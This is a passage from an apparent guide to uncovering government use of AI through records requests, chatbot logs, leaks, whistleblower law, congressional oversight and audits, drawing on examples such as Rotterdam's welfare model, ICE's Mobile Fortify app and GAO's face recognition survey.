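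Even the 24 clear denials may be misleading. New Orleans police gave one of them, but in 2020 The Lens, a local news site, reported that the department had been using face recognition through state and federal partners despite years of denials. That doesn't prove that the 2016 answer was false, but an agency can use a system without owning it, so it's worth requesting agreements with other agencies, as Georgetown did.

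The most complete disclosure came from the Dutch city of Rotterdam, which used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to pick welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Reporters asked governments across Europe for the code, training data and documents behind such systems. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report that they contacted dozens of cities and only Rotterdam gave them this level of access. Its first release included the source code and the list of variables, and it released the trained model after about another year of negotiation.

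The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of it instead. But the web file with the charts also contained the underlying data, without names or addresses, so the reporters got it by accident. They could then run the model and test how each of its 315 inputs changed a person's score. Parents, women, young people and people with poor Dutch tended to score as riskier.

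Getting the materials from Rotterdam took nearly two years. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) reported that six years passed between the model's first use and a full public account. Rotterdam had put the system on hold before it handed over the model, and other cities may be less willing to release one they still rely on. But the city did release its full list of variables, the kind of detail that the Dutch ministry had called too dangerous to publish.

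Luck and local attitudes explain some of the variation in what agencies release. Selin and Butcher (2024) sent an identical request to 248 state agencies and found that the strictness of state law only partly explained what they released. An agency's function, policy mission and leadership also mattered. Sending the same request to several agencies that use the same product is therefore worthwhile.

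### Chatbot logs as public records

Staff often use chatbots without a contract, an inventory entry or a security approval, so their chat histories may be the only official evidence of that use. In April 2023, Terse asked Seattle police for all employees' ChatGPT sessions on city-owned devices since that March (*ChatGPT chat history*, 2023). The request was easy to understand because it specified staff, device and date, but it left out work done on personal phones.

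Reporters at KNKX and Cascade PBS later asked nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and obtained thousands of pages (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). Bellingham and Everett answered fastest and most fully, while Seattle released its records in installments. The Bellingham and Everett logs came from nearly every department, although Everett had paid for only four standard subscriptions. Other Everett staff were using the free version, which would not appear in a contract database.

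Most of the chats were mundane, but some showed unlabeled use of AI in official work. Everett's mayor sent a member of Congress an entirely AI-generated letter, despite city guidance to label such material. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that a Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT for help steering a large contract to a preferred vendor, and that the city opened an independent investigation after the log became public.

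The logs also had gaps. The cities redacted some, including computer code for tracking homeless encampments, and released none from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used ChatGPT and Claude for work, but said the chats weren't saved because she hadn't logged in. An empty reply therefore doesn't necessarily mean that nobody used a chatbot, since the chats may not have been saved.

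Kyle's released chats were fairly tame. New Scientist, which made the request, reported that Kyle had asked why small firms were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*. One expert thought the release might set a precedent across government.

The release of Kyle's chats has so far been a weak precedent. Days after it, another requester sought the official AI prompts of four other ministers in the department. DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held the information but refused the request as "vexatious", a legal category that includes requests that are too burdensome. Another requester asked for the prompts of all the department's ministers, or of the Secretary of State alone if that cost too much. The fallback was sensible but produced nothing new, as DSIT (2025) replied that the information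 was accessible by other means, presumably meaning the Kyle file.

Other bodies said they had nothing to release. In *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation*, the Scottish Government said it held no transcripts, relying on its political advisers' word that they didn't use AI for government business. In December 2025 the regulator accepted the Home Office's reply that it held no information in response to a request about its use of ChatGPT. The decision, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), applied the civil standard, so the reply only had to be more likely true than not.

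Under the ICO's 2026 guidance, work-related AI output and the prompts behind it are subject to UK freedom of information law, and if the tool keeps past conversations, the public body must search them. American rules are less settled. CSDA's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026), written for California's local agencies, still treats it as an open question whether they must keep prompts. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports that the National Archives told federal agencies in August 2026 that no single approach fits all AI materials. Requesters should ask for logs and the agency's retention rules early, before someone deletes the logs.

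### Delays, fees and lawsuits

The federal backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Simple requests to the Education Department took an average of 171 days, and many reporters now use FOIA only for projects with deadlines as long as a book's. Staff cuts probably made the delays worse. In 2025 the Office of Personnel Management dismissed members of its records request team, and HHS closed the FOIA office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In Britain, requests to central government have reached record highs, according to Markson (2026) in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*.

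Fees are usually a smaller problem. Under FOIA, journalists and academic researchers pay only for copies, with the first 100 pages free. Other noncommercial requesters get the same free pages but pay for searching after the first two hours, while commercial requesters pay for search, review and copies. Agencies must waive fees if release would contribute significantly to public understanding and isn't mainly in the requester's commercial interest. In the UK, splitting a large request doesn't always get around the cost limit, because public bodies can add up the cost of similar requests made within 60 working days.

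A lawsuit can move a request up the queue, and it puts the burden on the agency to justify what it withholds. The agency normally has to give the court a list of the documents it is withholding, with a reason for each. The list may reveal an assessment or contract that the requester had only guessed existed. In 2025, 404 Media sued ICE to obtain its $2 million contract with Paragon, a spyware company. Spyware need not involve AI, but the same approach works for other immigration enforcement tools. A contract is a good target for a suit because it is a single document that the agency can't plausibly claim it couldn't find. Requesters who substantially win can recover their lawyers' fees.

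### Software that proposes the redactions

The government plans to use more AI to decide what to black out in public records. Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a Google tool for this work, the Interior Department uses a Microsoft tool, and the Justice Department uses tools from Veritone. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) attributes these details to a Washington Post investigation from that September. HHS was still testing its own system at the end of November, according to *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026).

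In one test, HHS's software processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, or about 11 per page. HHS says that human analysts review and approve every suggestion. At five seconds per redaction, the review would take one person about 207 hours, so either the checks are very quick or the software saves much less time than one would expect from the eight-hour processing time.

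HHS also reports an error rate below 5% and says that reviewers found no exposed names, personal addresses or identifying numbers in the pages they checked by hand. The bigger worry for requesters is the opposite error, when software hides something the public has a right to see. A tool tuned never to miss a name could make that error often and still pass HHS's check. Under the ICO's guidance, staff who use AI to redact need to be confident that they aren't improperly withholding information.

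FOIA requires agencies to mark the exemption beside each redaction where that is technically feasible, and a requester can appeal a redaction that looks suspicious. The requester can also use the appeal to ask whether software proposed the redaction and who approved it. HHS says its system gives a reason for every decision. If HHS keeps those reasons, a requester can ask for them, although the department may well claim that they are internal deliberation.

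## Leaks and whistleblowers

A records request works best when the requester can name the system, and sometimes only an insider can supply the name. In June 2025 leaked emails revealed Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that US immigration officers carry on their phones. DHS did not list the app in its AI inventory until the following January. Reporters have since obtained other records about it, so readers can check the leak against official documents and see what each source added.

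### How Mobile Fortify became public

404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* first reported the app, based on emails that ICE had sent to everyone in its deportation branch. An officer points a phone's camera at someone's face or fingers, and the app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems look for a match and return a name and other details.

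Many of the other dates come from records that surfaced later. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the earliest of these records to February 2025. It is a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that privacy officers use to decide whether a system needs a full privacy assessment. The start dates come from the inventory, as reported in Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants*.

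| Date | What happened | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | DHS reviews the app's effect on privacy | Records request, fall 2025 |
| Early May 2025 | CBP starts using the app | Inventory, January 2026 |
| May 20, 2025 | ICE gets access | Inventory, January 2026 |
| June 26, 2025 | 404 Media reports on the app | Leaked emails |
| July 2025 | 404 Media describes the user manuals; DHS updates its inventory without the app | Internal manuals; comparison with the next inventory |
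| September 11, 2025 | Nine Democratic senators urge ICE to stop using the app | Their letter |
| October 29, 2025 | CBP confirms that its agents use the app | News report |
| January 28, 2026 | DHS lists the app for both ICE and CBP | Inventory |

ICE had been using the app for 37 days when 404 Media reported on it. DHS listed it 216 days later, 253 days after ICE began using it.

A related app took much longer to come to light. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported on June 5, 2026, based on public records, that ICE planned to give a face recognition app to potentially more than 1,000 local police agencies. According to the tracking project, the app had launched 254 days earlier, on September 24, 2025. The comparison is rough because the police app may be a version of Mobile Fortify, and 404 Media had reported on a similar app in November.

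DHS's July 2025 inventory update must have left out Mobile Fortify, because FedScoop counted the app among the uses DHS had added since that update. The app was already in the news, but its omission doesn't prove that DHS was hiding it. The next full inventory wasn't due until January, and DHS may have compiled the July list before officers had the app.

DHS's response in October is harder to explain. CBP had confirmed that its agents used the app, but DHS said it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". Three months later, DHS published two inventory entries about the app.

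### What each source added

The emails showed that ICE had given the app to officers in the field for use on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", and that the app relied on a CBP system ordinarily used when people enter or leave the country. This raised a legal question about its use inside the country, which members of Congress soon asked.

404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reported, based on the manuals, that officers could compare a face with 200 million images and see the person's name, birth date, nationality and any deportation order. The app used records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and the states, and ICE could later add commercial databases.

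404 Media, which already knew the app's name, used FOIA to get the privacy analysis. Its article *You Can’t Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE’s Facial Recognition App* reported that DHS keeps the photos, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. The analysis also shows why no privacy assessment of the app had appeared. According to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), the analysis stated that the app required an assessment, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient". One of the older assessments they relied on covers an enforcement database.

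According to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, the inventory entries were the first official confirmation that the Japanese company NEC provides the app's matching technology. ICE has no contract with NEC and accesses NEC's software through CBP, so a search of ICE's contracts for face recognition vendors would have missed NEC.

DHS also admitted in the ICE entry that, eight months after officers got the app, ICE was still working on pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, independent review, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. The high-impact rules gave ICE until April 2026 to finish these safeguards. FedScoop found that DHS had generally filled in fields like these by July 2026, so the January entry may be out of date.

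None of these sources showed how often officers used the app. WIRED reported in February 2026 that they had used it 100,000 times, according to the tracking project. WIRED also reported that DHS had approved the app after dismantling its centralized privacy reviews. An inventory entry would not normally include either fact.

### Checking a leak and protecting its source

Anyone can forge an email, so reporters look for details they can confirm elsewhere. They ask how the source got the document, and whether its names, office titles and formatting match genuine ones from the same agency. They also look for a second, independent source. Then they put the main claims to the agency, but don't treat a lack of reply as confirmation. The agency may deny the claims, correct them or ask the reporter to withhold something.

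Three Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to the DHS secretary about the Mobile Fortify app, and 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App* noted that the letter's footnotes cited an email similar to the leaked one. Reporters can rarely arrange this kind of check. The second email strengthens the evidence, although the same person could have sent both. The privacy analysis and the inventory later confirmed the leak's main points.

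A genuine document can still mislead. An email telling staff to use a new tool is strong evidence that the agency has released it, but weak evidence that staff are using it or that it works. According to the House letter, ICE deployed Mobile Fortify while it was still in beta testing, so its features could have changed since the manuals were written.

Sharing or publishing the leaked document itself can expose the source. In 2017 the news site The Intercept showed the government a copy of a secret National Security Agency report to check that it was genuine. Creases suggested that someone had printed it. The agency found that six people had done so, and that one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed the site from a work computer. She received a prison sentence of more than five years.

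Reporters can reduce the risk of exposing a source by quoting or retyping a document instead of publishing the file, and by asking how many people could have opened it. An email sent to a whole branch of ICE is much safer to quote than a memo sent to five managers. 404 Media asks people who know about the app to write on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and to use a device that doesn't belong to their employer.

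### Whom an insider may tell

A person who wants legal protection should talk to a lawyer before contacting a reporter, because protection depends on who is speaking, who they tell and what the information shows. The table gives the main US rules and one proposal.

| Insider | Main law | Whom they may tell | Is going to the press protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most federal employees | Whistleblower Protection Act | Anyone, unless a statute forbids it or the information is classified | Yes, within those limits |
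| Staff of federal contractors and grantees | Section 4712 of title 41 | Congress, inspectors general, GAO, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, responsible managers | No |
| Intelligence personnel | Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act and related rules | Inspectors general, and through them the congressional intelligence committees | No |
| Private AI workers (proposed) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, responsible managers | No |

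Federal employees, including ICE officers, have the widest choice of where to disclose information. They must reasonably believe it shows a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can give classified information to an inspector general but not to a reporter.

Labels such as "law enforcement sensitive" matter less than many employees probably assume. *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) concerned an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut marshals from overnight flights. The department's regulations restricted the information, but the Supreme Court held that only a statute could take away the marshal's whistleblower protection. An employee could still lose that protection by disclosing information that a statute restricts, such as personal records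 covered by the Privacy Act.

An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board. But President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel in February 2025, and for several months that year the board had too few members to decide cases.

Contractors' staff are often the people who know which model is inside a product. The law protects them if they report a problem with a federal contract to someone on the list above, but not if they tell a journalist. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the same protection covers employees of subcontractors, which should help if the model comes from a company further down the chain. It does not cover contractors working for intelligence agencies.

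Intelligence personnel have a narrower route to Congress. They can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass a credible complaint to the intelligence committees. Differences of opinion about public policy don't count as urgent concerns. An analyst who thinks a model is too unreliable for choosing targets might therefore have to show a serious abuse or a violation of law.

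Inspectors general suit insiders who want to stay anonymous, since the law bars them from revealing an employee's identity without consent unless disclosure becomes unavoidable. They can also demand the agency's records, so the insider may only need to tell them what to look for.

### The bill for AI whistleblowers

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to committee the same day. In May 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 showed no later action on it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defense bill in June 2026.

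By mid-October the House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Readers can check whether the final defense act includes the amendment. The separate bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would bar employers from retaliating against employees or independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Workers who win a retaliation claim could get their jobs back with double back pay.

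The bill would help most where a vendor's engineer knows that an agency is misusing the vendor's model. It would probably do little for the agency's own staff, because it defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce, and courts usually presume that "person" doesn't include the federal government.

The bill also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. Agencies are most likely to run a model without knowing it in products like these. The exclusion may be incomplete, because the bill uses the same five descriptions of AI as the 2019 defense authorization act, and the one about sets of techniques doesn't depend on the excluded category.

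Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill would not protect a worker who goes public after the official channels have failed. They argue that its phrase about failing to respond appropriately would let an employer defend itself by pointing to any response, however weak.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already protects some AI workers. Sayidali and colleagues note that it covers safety disclosures only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. Disclosing only that a welfare office uses an unlisted model would fall far short of the catastrophic-risk threshold.

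### When secrecy is lawful

All these laws protect reports of wrongdoing or danger, but an agency can legally use AI without telling the public. The inventory rules exempt some AI and let agencies list much of the rest months after adopting it.

An ICE employee who told the public about Mobile Fortify in June 2025 would not have exposed a violation of the inventory or high-impact safeguard requirements, because neither was due for months. The employee would have needed another ground for whistleblower protection. The most promising is the missing privacy assessment, since the form had stated that the app needed one. Scanning citizens with a system built for the border might also have counted as an abuse of authority. The Merit Systems Protection Board or a court would have decided whether the employee's belief in either ground was reasonable, but only after the employee had taken the risk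 of speaking out.

By contrast, in 2025 the Small Business Administration had still not published the inventory that a statute required. An employee could have reported this to Congress or an inspector general much more safely, because they could have cited the law.

An insider without legal grounds to disclose a record can sometimes tell a requester which one to ask for. The agency then decides what to release, though giving someone the exact title of an unclassified document is still a disclosure and may anger an employer.

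### Which systems leak

People risk leaking when something bothers them. Mobile Fortify was an obvious candidate for a leak because officers used it on strangers in the street, civil liberties groups had long warned about face recognition, and thousands of staff received the email about it. A model that ranks benefit claims for review may affect more people, but the few employees who understand it may see nothing wrong with it. If one of them did and leaked it, the agency would have few suspects.

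Leaks depend partly on which agencies reporters cover. A newsroom that covers ICE closely will hear from ICE staff, while few reporters cultivate sources in the agencies that inspect grain or manage pensions. The absence of leaks about an agency is therefore very weak evidence that it has no unlisted AI, and leaks can't be used to estimate how many systems are missing from an inventory.

Public knowledge of military AI systems depends on insiders more than most because no public list covers these systems. Leaks about the classified use of Anthropic's Claude are one example. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. Six Israeli intelligence officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and one said that checking a target took about 20 seconds.

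The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The accounts of six officers with direct experience of the system are good evidence that it existed and influenced targeting. They are weaker evidence of how the software worked, which is what the army disputed, and outsiders had no inventory entry or contract that could settle the question.

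A leaked list avoids part of this bias. Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem* described a 12-page document from May 2024, which 404 Media obtained and published. ICE's investigative branch wrote it to tell staff which systems they could use and how to request access. It lists 115 systems, including the face recognition service Clearview AI and Traffic Jam, which uses AI to search online sex advertisements. Many of the others are ordinary databases that probably would not have prompted anyone to call a reporter.

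The list is old, so some subscriptions may have ended, and it doesn't include Mobile Fortify or Palantir's ELITE or ImmigrationOS. It doesn't show how often staff used each system. It also isn't limited to AI, so a searcher has to work out which of the 115 systems contain a model. But it provides exact names to compare with the DHS inventory and to use in records requests. Reporters looking for less controversial systems could ask their sources for similar documents, such as a software catalog, a license report or a help-desk directory.

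## Questions, subpoenas and audits

The leaked ICE staff guide gave outsiders 115 system names to ask about, but nobody outside government can make ICE answer. Legislators and auditors have powers that reporters and people filing records requests lack. The table lists these powers roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What comes back | How an agency can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | A short public statement | Answer a different question, or give no number |
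| Committee letter | A reply, sometimes with documents or a private briefing | Reply late, in part or never |
| Hearing | Spoken answers that members can follow up at once | Send a witness who doesn't know, or no witness |
| Reporting duty in law | A regular document that nobody has to ask for | Use an exemption, read the definition narrowly or miss the deadline |
| Subpoena | Documents or sworn testimony | Refuse, and leave the matter to the courts |
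| Audit with a right of access | Findings from the agency's own records and staff | Keep no records, or get the audit stopped |

### Written questions about the British register

In July 2025 Feryal Clark, a minister at DSIT, the UK's technology department, told Parliament that "over 70 records" had gone into the register of algorithmic tools. In November another DSIT minister, Murray, put the figure at "over 36", which was technically true but badly out of date.

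The July question was about safeguards for transparency, and the November one was about buying AI from private companies. Neither member of Parliament had asked for a count. Ministers added the numbers as supporting detail, which may be why nobody caught the mistake. Murray also said that all arm's-length bodies must file records, whereas Clark had correctly limited the duty to some of them. Anyone relying on the November answer could accuse a body of breaking a rule that doesn't apply to it.

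In January 2026, a member asked how many AI tools were live across central government, along with questions on three other matters. Murray replied in February without giving a total, saying that departments were deploying "a growing number" and that no mandatory reporting system counted them all. He answered the other parts more fully.

Eleven days earlier, Murray had answered a simpler question about whether the department kept or planned a register of AI systems across government. He described the existing register, which leaves out most internal tools, but did not say yes or no. Together, the two February answers imply that the department had no government-wide register and no plans for one.

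Asking one thing at a time works better, as does asking for the date of any figure. Good questions are whether the department has a list of its live AI tools, which team keeps it, and when the team last updated it. If there is a list, a researcher can file a records request for it by name. If the minister replies that the information isn't held centrally, the next step is to ask each department the same question. British ministers can decline to answer if finding the information would cost more than £850.

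### Letters and hearings

The US Congress has no equivalent of these parliamentary questions, so its members mostly write letters. On January 29, 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine asked the DHS inspector general to audit whether the department's immigration purchases had led to violations of privacy law. Cuffari (2026), the inspector general, replied a week later that his office had just announced an audit of how DHS collects, shares and secures biometric and personal data for immigration enforcement. He wrote that the audit would address "a number of the questions" in their letter and offered to brief them when it was published.

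The senators quickly got a reply that named an audit but did not commit to examining the purchases themselves. A searcher can still use the reply, because the audit's stated objective shows which questions the report should answer.

Members of the minority party can write to anyone but can't force a response. The National Law Review describes Democrats using such letters to build a record for when they chair committees. Their unanswered letters from 2025 and 2026 are therefore a good guide to what they may subpoena in 2027.

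Rapallo (2026) writes in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* that the debate over how Democrats should oppose the administration has been vague about which oversight tools a minority has. One is a 1928 law under which any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, can request information that an agency "shall" provide. It is unclear whether a court would enforce this. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that members could sue to enforce a request, but the Supreme Court erased that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case.

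Hearings are harder to evade than letters because members can follow up. DSIT's top official admitted at a Public Accounts Committee hearing that the British register "is not a complete list", after ministers had given only totals in written answers. Officials who can't answer often promise to write later. British committees publish much of this correspondence, including the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a June follow-up to its report on AI in government.

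A hearing is of little use if the right witness doesn't come. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to appear at a December 3 Senate hearing about the chipmaker Nvidia but came off the witness list.

### Reporting duties

Unlike a question, the yearly AI inventory requirement also reaches agencies nobody has thought to ask about. But its exemptions leave gaps, including for auditors. When GAO studied generative AI at 12 agencies, it had inventories from only 11, because the Defense Department doesn't have to file one.

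Congress also often uses the yearly defense and spending bills, and the committee reports that accompany them, to tell an agency to report on a particular program by a particular date. It sometimes withholds part of the agency's budget until the report arrives, which is a stronger incentive to comply than anything in the inventory law. Many of these agency reports are unclassified, and a searcher who finds the requirement in a bill can request the report by name.

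### Subpoenas after January 2027

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on January 3, 2027, which will give them the power to issue subpoenas. Many House committee chairs can issue them alone. Senate chairs generally need a committee vote or the agreement of the senior minority member.

A congressional subpoena can reach records that an agency could withhold from a public requester. Agencies can't use the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to withhold information from Congress, so a committee can demand draft impact assessments or a vendor's test results. The administration can still claim executive privilege, the president's asserted right to keep some internal advice confidential.

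Enforcement is the main difficulty. A house of Congress can vote to hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026) says the current department may be less likely to act for a Democratic chair. Either house can also authorize a civil lawsuit, but the law that lets the Senate sue doesn't cover most refusals by federal officials acting in their official capacity, so the House is better placed to take an agency to court.

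Precedents suggest that congressional oversight will be slow. After Democrats won the House in 2018, the first Trump administration often resisted requests or fought them in court, according to Covington's *Today's Press Release Could Be Tomorrow's Subpoena* (2026). The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and didn't question him until June 2021. A committee that subpoenas an agency's AI records in early 2027 could still be in court after the inventory law lapses in 2028.

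Democrats say they will sue if the White House evades their subpoenas, according to *Democrats pledge 'aggressive' oversight agenda of Trump* (Bullis, 2026). *Democrats plan investigations of Trump* (News From The States, 2026) reported in November that the Justice Department had written to leading Democrats to raise the possibility of prosecuting them over aggressive oversight. The department's argument relies on the phrase "legitimate legislative purpose", which comes from the Supreme Court's test for a valid congressional subpoena. An inquiry into AI inventories should pass that test easily, since Congress has to decide whether to renew the law that requires them. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for their legislative acts.

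Committees may learn more about agencies' AI use from companies than from the agencies themselves, because a model's maker or reseller has account lists and bills that may show which agencies use which models. A company that sells a product with an embedded model also knows whose model it is, which the agency may not. King & Spalding's *Where Do We Go From Here* expects Democratic investigators to turn to the private sector quickly when agencies resist. Companies can't claim executive privilege, though they couldn't give classified details to staff who lack clearance.

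Unlisted AI may not be a high priority for any committee. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of planned investigations has categories for surveillance and for government technology, but every entry for November 23 was about Nvidia. Someone who wants a committee to act should give its staff the name of a system, the office that runs it and the document to request.

### How committees learn about classified AI

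Committees hear about classified systems in closed briefings. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. The president can limit notice of covert action to eight congressional leaders from both parties.

The Defense Department has separate rules for special access programs, which are classified programs with extra limits on who may know about them. It must report on them to the defense committees every year and notify the committees 30 days before it starts a new one. The secretary can leave sensitive details out of the report, but must then give them to the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

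The rules for telling Congress about covert actions and special access programs weren't written with AI in mind. A chatbot on a classified network may be neither, so whether a committee hears about it can depend on what the agency thinks is worth raising and what members think to ask. Senators sometimes have to call for a briefing in public, as Andy Kim did over Nvidia in November 2026.

Members of Congress who get a briefing may not be able to do much with it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president about a secret surveillance program, saying that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff. A member told that a language model helps select targets would probably face the same difficulty, and couldn't tell the public either.

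Senior members of both parties already attend the briefings, so the change of control matters less here than for subpoenas. The new chairs gain the power to call closed hearings and to shape the classified parts of the defense and intelligence bills. Outsiders can read the public parts of those bills, which sometimes name AI programs.

### How auditors find systems that managers don't know about

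GAO has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue for them, although the president can block suits for some intelligence records. Under its own rules, GAO gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as those from the chair, so the minority party doesn't have to win a majority to get an audit.

Inspectors general can see their own agency's records, but they are easier to obstruct because they work inside the agency. The DHS secretary can halt an audit on grounds such as national security, and must then notify Congress. In February 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth accused the secretary of "intimidating" the inspector general over investigations into Border Patrol agents' use of force, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Inspector General launches investigations into ICE, CBP*. Her allegation doesn't concern AI, but it is a reason to check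 whether a promised audit appears.

An auditor who suspects that managers don't know everything their staff use can work in four steps:

1. Survey every unit, including those with no technology staff. Ask about systems the unit owns and about other people's systems that it uses.
2. Interview the people who do the work, and ask them to show what is on their screens. A manager may have filled in the survey.
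3. Read the logs. Sign-in records, web traffic to AI companies, purchase card statements and cloud bills can all reveal a tool.
4. Compare the results and investigate every mismatch.

Suppose the survey finds 18 tools and the logs show 15, with 12 in both. Then three tools are in use that nobody reported. Six reported tools don't appear in the logs, perhaps because nobody uses them or because they run on a partner's computers. The auditor has to ask the staff which explanation applies to each.

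#### GAO's survey of face recognition

GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) shows why it matters to ask about systems that agencies use but don't own. GAO sent a questionnaire to 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers, then requested documents and interviewed officials. Twenty agencies owned or used face recognition systems. Three only owned a system, 12 only used someone else's, and five did both. GAO counted it as use if an agency's staff asked another body to run a search for them, and such a search would not appear in the agency's own logs.

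Fourteen agencies used non-federal systems, such as a state's or a company's, in criminal investigations. Thirteen of them had no way to track which ones their staff used. The other, ICE, was setting up log-in sheets and a list of approved tools. The criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service and the Postal Inspection Service each said they didn't track this because they didn't own the systems.

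Officials at one agency, which GAO did not name, said that their employees used no outside systems. The agency then polled its staff and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on an outside system. Someone filing a records request would probably have received the same denial, also made in good faith, and could not have required the agency to poll its staff.

The numbers are probably too low. Staff at one agency had to answer from memory, and GAO's questions about outside systems covered only two years because some agencies couldn't vouch for anything older. GAO also surveyed only 42 of the 86 federal law enforcement agencies and removed sensitive details from the public version.

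The agencies' progress is unusually easy to follow because GAO publishes the status of each recommendation. It had recommended that each of the 13 agencies track outside systems and assess their risks. By March 2026, 11 had a tracking mechanism. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the Drug Enforcement Administration did not, and said they were waiting for a Justice Department policy that was on hold. The State Department's security bureau did not have a mechanism until August 2025, and GAO was still checking whether it would cover face recognition.

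Of the 26 recommendations, GAO had closed 17 as implemented and four as no longer valid, leaving five open. It closed the four because the agencies said they had stopped using outside face recognition or had no plans to use it. One of them, the Fish and Wildlife Service, had deactivated all its accounts. The audit may have helped end some uses as well as reveal them, though GAO doesn't claim it caused agencies to stop. The mechanisms can miss the kind of unauthorized searches the poll found, because they mostly rely on staff to report or seek approval for what they use.

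#### The audit of DHS's own reporting

The DHS inspector general audited how the department collects data for its AI inventory. The audit came out on January 30, 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. The inspector general found that neither the department nor its components had a formal procedure for gathering and checking the data in the mandatory AI reports, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

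DHS initially left 66 use cases, including ICE's face recognition system, out of its mandatory reporting, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). It also documented 13 use cases at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The two groups may overlap, so the numbers shouldn't be added together.

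ICE's omission is significant because GAO had found ICE ahead of the other agencies in tracking face recognition. An agency can track a system for its own purposes and still leave it off the public inventory if the people who track it aren't the ones who compile the inventory.

The inspector general also found that the DHS privacy office had no reliable way to identify which privacy compliance reviews were due, and that some reviews of generative AI tools were incomplete. A DHS system may therefore lack a review because nobody noticed one was due.

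DHS accepted all 20 of the audit's recommendations. One was that its components should follow a department-wide process to "identify, assess and track AI use cases", according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). GAO had separately told the department to verify the accuracy of its inventory.

#### Surveys by the British and Dutch auditors

An audit office's legal powers matter only if it uses them, and two of the best-known national studies of government AI relied mainly on questionnaires. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) drew on a survey that 87 British public bodies answered in autumn 2023. Of these, 32 (37%) had deployed AI, with 74 use cases between them.

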